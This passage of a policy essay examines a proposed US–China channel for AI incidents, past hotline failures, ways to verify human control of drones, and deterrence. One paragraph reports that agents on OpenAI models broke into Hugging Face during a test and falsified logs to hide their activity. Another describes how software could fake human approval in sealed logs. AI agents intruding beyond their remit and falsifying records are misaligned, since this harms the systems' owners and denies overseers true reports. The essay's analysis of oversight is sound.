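InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that Bessent pushed for the channel in the meetings to prepare for the September summit. It adds that the White House gave no start date and that nobody has specified which incidents would justify a message or what it should contain. On 10 November Bessent still spoke of an agreement to establish the channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Shenzhen meeting produced no announcement that the channel had opened. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

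American specialists interviewed by VOA differed on when to use the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested sending a message whenever an autonomous AI agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings would reserve the channel for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce far more messages. Frequent use would give officials practice and a record of ordinary incidents, as the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers did for missile launches, but a government would also be admitting an intrusion each time it sent a message.

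None of these examples involves a weapon firing by mistake. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and said that the two leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting nuclear command systems. If the governments want the channel to cover military accidents, they should say so, because the people who run it may otherwise have no access to the armed forces.

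Neither side has publicly named a contact for the channel, whereas the 1963 US–Soviet hotline linked the two heads of government. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government has an institution that combines the technical capacity to evaluate models with authority over national security. Triolo thinks the channel would need its own technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes. These staff could understand a model's failure, but a general would have no obvious reason to wait for their opinion before responding to an attack.

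The channel also depends on companies telling their governments about incidents, and Triolo says both countries would first need rules that require this. Reporting can be slow because a company may not immediately know that its own systems were involved. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

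If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank instead, the American government could not have told Beijing whose they were for about a week after the attack ended. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that a rival could easily mistake such an incident for intentional escalation. A quick message admitting that the US government did not yet know whose agents they were might still be useful, especially if it offered to help trace the attack.

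### Whether anyone would answer

In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island without permission. The US ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, spent about twelve hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials, even though a hotline had linked the two presidents since 1998. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until the US delivered a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing.

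In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China fired missiles into the waters around the island and cancelled planned military talks, including a forum on safety at sea. Six months later the United States shot down the Chinese balloon, and China's defence minister declined Washington's call. His ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

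The delay in 2001 and the refusals of 2022 and 2023 probably had different causes. In 2001, Chinese officials may not have dared to speak until their leaders had settled on a position, and a better telephone would not have changed that. In 2022 and 2023, China stayed silent as a punishment. Chinese officers have also argued that crisis lines make the United States more willing to operate near China's coast, much as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. A government that holds this view has reason to keep the line unreliable.

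China has sometimes accepted such calls. In October 2020 and January 2021 the top American general, Mark Milley, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, because intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. Li took both calls, and Milley told him that no attack was coming. China may have accepted these calls because Milley was offering reassurance it wanted, and refused in 2023 because a conversation would have helped Washington close an embarrassing episode on its own terms, though four episodes are too few to be sure.

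They do suggest that China would be more likely to answer a call on an AI channel if an American official wanted to explain an American malfunction than if the official demanded an explanation for a Chinese one. The second kind of call matters just as much, because a malfunctioning Chinese system would frighten American commanders.

Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful in tense periods if both sides protect the sensitive information that passes through it. Its technical character alone would not protect the channel from suspension. In 2022 China also suspended climate talks, although they had nothing to do with Taiwan. Geopolitechs compares China's approach to AI with its approach to those talks.

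The pause in military contacts gives a little evidence on whether losing communication makes unilateral behaviour worse. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. They became less frequent after Biden and Xi agreed that November to restore military talks. But the increase had begun before China cut contact, and the same political decision probably led to both the talks and the drop in intercepts. It seems more likely that rivalry caused both the pause and the intercepts than that the pause caused the intercepts.

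Washington and Beijing could easily check whether the AI incident channel is monitored by sending a test message every day. Operators on the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow sent each other test messages every hour. Daily tests would show who answers and how quickly, and if they suddenly stopped, that would be a warning.

### How a promise of human control could be checked

Inspectors cannot verify human control by counting equipment, because an operator may be able to change one setting and let the same drone attack without approval. The table lists five ways to check a promise of human control and the weakness of each.

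| Method | What it could reveal | What secrets it could expose | How a software change could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Which decisions a government says people must make | Few | A new setting makes the declaration false overnight |
| Shared test methods | How well operators catch a system's mistakes | Weak points, if the sides also exchange results | Test one version and field another |
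| Tamper-evident logs | Who approved an attack, when and on what information | Targets, tactics and intelligence sources | Switch off logging, or let a program give the approval |
| Inspection | Whether a weapon has a working control link and a lock on firing | How the system recognises targets | Install an update after the inspectors leave |
| Monitoring of computing hardware | Large training runs | Where a country's computers are and how it uses them | Train elsewhere, or run a finished model on a few chips |

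**Declarations** are useful mainly for clarifying what the promise's terms mean. A Pentagon directive from 2012, revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve every attack. China has published nothing as detailed. If each side listed ten examples and said which it would allow, they might discover that they understood the Shenzhen promise differently. Either side could make a false declaration without consequences until somebody exposed it.

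Bessent said before the summit that the two sides expected to exchange test methods for advanced models. Testing human control would require testing the operators as well as the software. Examiners could insert 100 wrong targets into an exercise and count how many the operators reject. If they reject only five, human approval is close to a formality. Each country could run such a test at home and share the method but not the score. That would reveal little to a rival, but it would also provide little evidence that the country's operators catch errors. The tests would also have to be repeated every few weeks if the software changed that often.

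**Tamper-evident logs** come closest to recording the thing promised. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a version of this in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). The weapon's control station records each approval and seals the record with a hash, a short code computed from the file, which changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Each new hash also covers the one before it:

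hash of record *n* = H(hash of record *n* − 1, record *n*)

H is the public rule for computing the code, or hash. Once a week, each government gives the other its latest hash, which reveals nothing about the records. In a dispute, the government that holds the relevant record discloses it and shows how it fits into the chain. If that government had changed the record after the weekly exchange, the hashes would no longer match.

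Sealing a record proves that nobody changed it later, but not that it was true when it was made or that every attack has a record. A program could press "approve" and enter an officer's name. The approval times might expose this, since a person who approves 60 attacks a minute is not examining them, but the program could be set to wait 30 seconds before each approval. When a jammer cuts a drone's link, the control station has a record of the launch but not of the final choice of target, and the drone's own log is destroyed when it explodes.

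Random checks are good at finding routine cheating. If 5 per cent of the records were false and inspectors could recognise a false one, opening 30 at random would have about a 79 per cent chance of exposing at least one (1 − 0.95³⁰). But a government that plans to drop human approval only in a crisis would have no false records in peacetime, so inspectors could open every file and find nothing wrong.

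Inspectors visiting a base could check the hash of a drone's software against that of an approved copy. They could also look for a physical lock, such as a firing circuit that stays open until an operator's signal closes it. Such a lock is better than a software rule because an update cannot remove it, and inspectors could examine the wiring without seeing how the drone recognises a tank. Technicians could still bypass the lock with a piece of wire, and they would be tempted to in any war with heavy jamming. Inspecting the software itself involves the transparency trade-off, because whatever proves compliance may also help the rival to attack.

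**Monitoring computing hardware** works best for limits on building large models. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips save occasional snapshots of a model in training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account of how it trained the model. Monitoring helps much less with limits on how models are used, as a rough calculation shows. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training a model with 10²⁶ operations would occupy 30,000 chips for about 96 days, and the data centre's power supply would be hard to hide. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a 1,000-token recommendation, or half a second on one chip. It would take longer in practice, but satellite images would not reveal it.

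Neither country is likely to trust monitoring equipment made by the other. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, over alleged tracking and shut-off functions in a chip sold to China. Nvidia denied building them. American export rules also push China towards its own chips. Bessent said in November that Chinese firms were ordering few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they may buy. Washington tightened the rules again three days before the Shenzhen meeting. As China designs more of its own chips, fewer of the chips it uses would carry a monitor that the United States had approved.

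A realistic arrangement might combine an agreed list of examples, a physical lock on a few of the most dangerous weapons, and sealed logs for disputed attacks. Most of its value would come after an incident, when a government could prove that an officer had approved the attack or that a machine had acted without approval. Leaders might also be a little more careful if they expected to have to open the logs. During the incident, the rival would still have to rely on the other government's word.

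### Talks, cheating and deterrence

There is a case for continuing the talks even without strict verification. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and build some confidence, according to VOA. He also says September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China believes it can still catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic first goal is a conversation about how each side sees the risks.

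Such a conversation might prevent some mistakes. For example, an American officer who knows that Chinese drones return to base when they lose contact will be less alarmed when several turn at once. But officials can learn this only if armed forces take part, and the known plans for the dialogue concern advanced models and their testing. Liao says specialists still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Working through such scenarios together would help more in a crisis than another general promise.

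Sceptics argue that an unverified promise binds only the more honest side. An American violation would have a fair chance of reaching the press, as the mistaken report about the Chinese ship did, while China has no free press or opposition senators to expose violations by its armed forces. The closest precedent partly supports the sceptics. In September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama promised that neither government would steal business secrets by hacking. The security company FireEye reported the following year that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen steeply, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

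FireEye also found that the decline had begun in mid-2014, a year before the promise, and pointed to Chinese military reforms and American pressure as possible reasons. So the promise may not have caused the good behaviour, and it may have done little harm to the side that kept it. The objection is strongest when keeping a promise means giving up something valuable, and Bessent's version requires very little of either country. The objection would become serious if Washington agreed that a person must approve every drone attack and Beijing secretly did not comply.

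Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put more faith in mutual deterrence. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes "mutual assured AI malfunction". In this account, if one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and as a last resort by striking its data centres. Each government knows this and therefore holds back. Deterrence of this kind needs no treaty or inspectors, provided rivals can see the project and are able to sabotage it.

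This could restrain the training of very large models, which happens in a few conspicuous places. It would do less to restrain military AI already in service. Destroying a data centre does not disable the software on drones that have left the factory, and outsiders cannot tell when a rival has switched them to automatic. The sabotage would also be a unilateral attack, and governments might use AI to carry it out.

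Ordinary deterrence is more relevant to a crisis. A government that expects heavy retaliation for any attack, even an accidental one, has good reason to keep people in charge of its weapons. A channel for explaining accidents could weaken that incentive. Suppose that putting drones on automatic is worth 8 to a government but carries a 5 per cent chance of an accidental attack, for which the rival would retaliate with damage of 200 on the same scale. The expected damage is 10, so the government keeps the drones under manual control. If the channel lets it avert retaliation for half of its accidents, the expected damage falls to 5 and the automatic setting becomes worthwhile.

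If the automatic setting were worth 12 instead, the government would choose it with or without the channel, and the channel would halve the chance of retaliation. The channel's value therefore depends on how much each side wants autonomy. The fighting in Ukraine suggests that armed forces under heavy jamming want it badly. If so, the channel probably prevents more harm than it encourages.

Deterrence alone does not keep an accident from escalating. A government that treats every malfunction of a rival's systems as deliberate will sometimes retaliate against a rival that never meant to attack, and the rival may then feel obliged to respond. Deterrence also works only if each side knows beforehand what the other would punish, so the two sides have to tell each other. Even a government that trusts deterrence more than promises therefore benefits from talks and a hotline that the other side answers.
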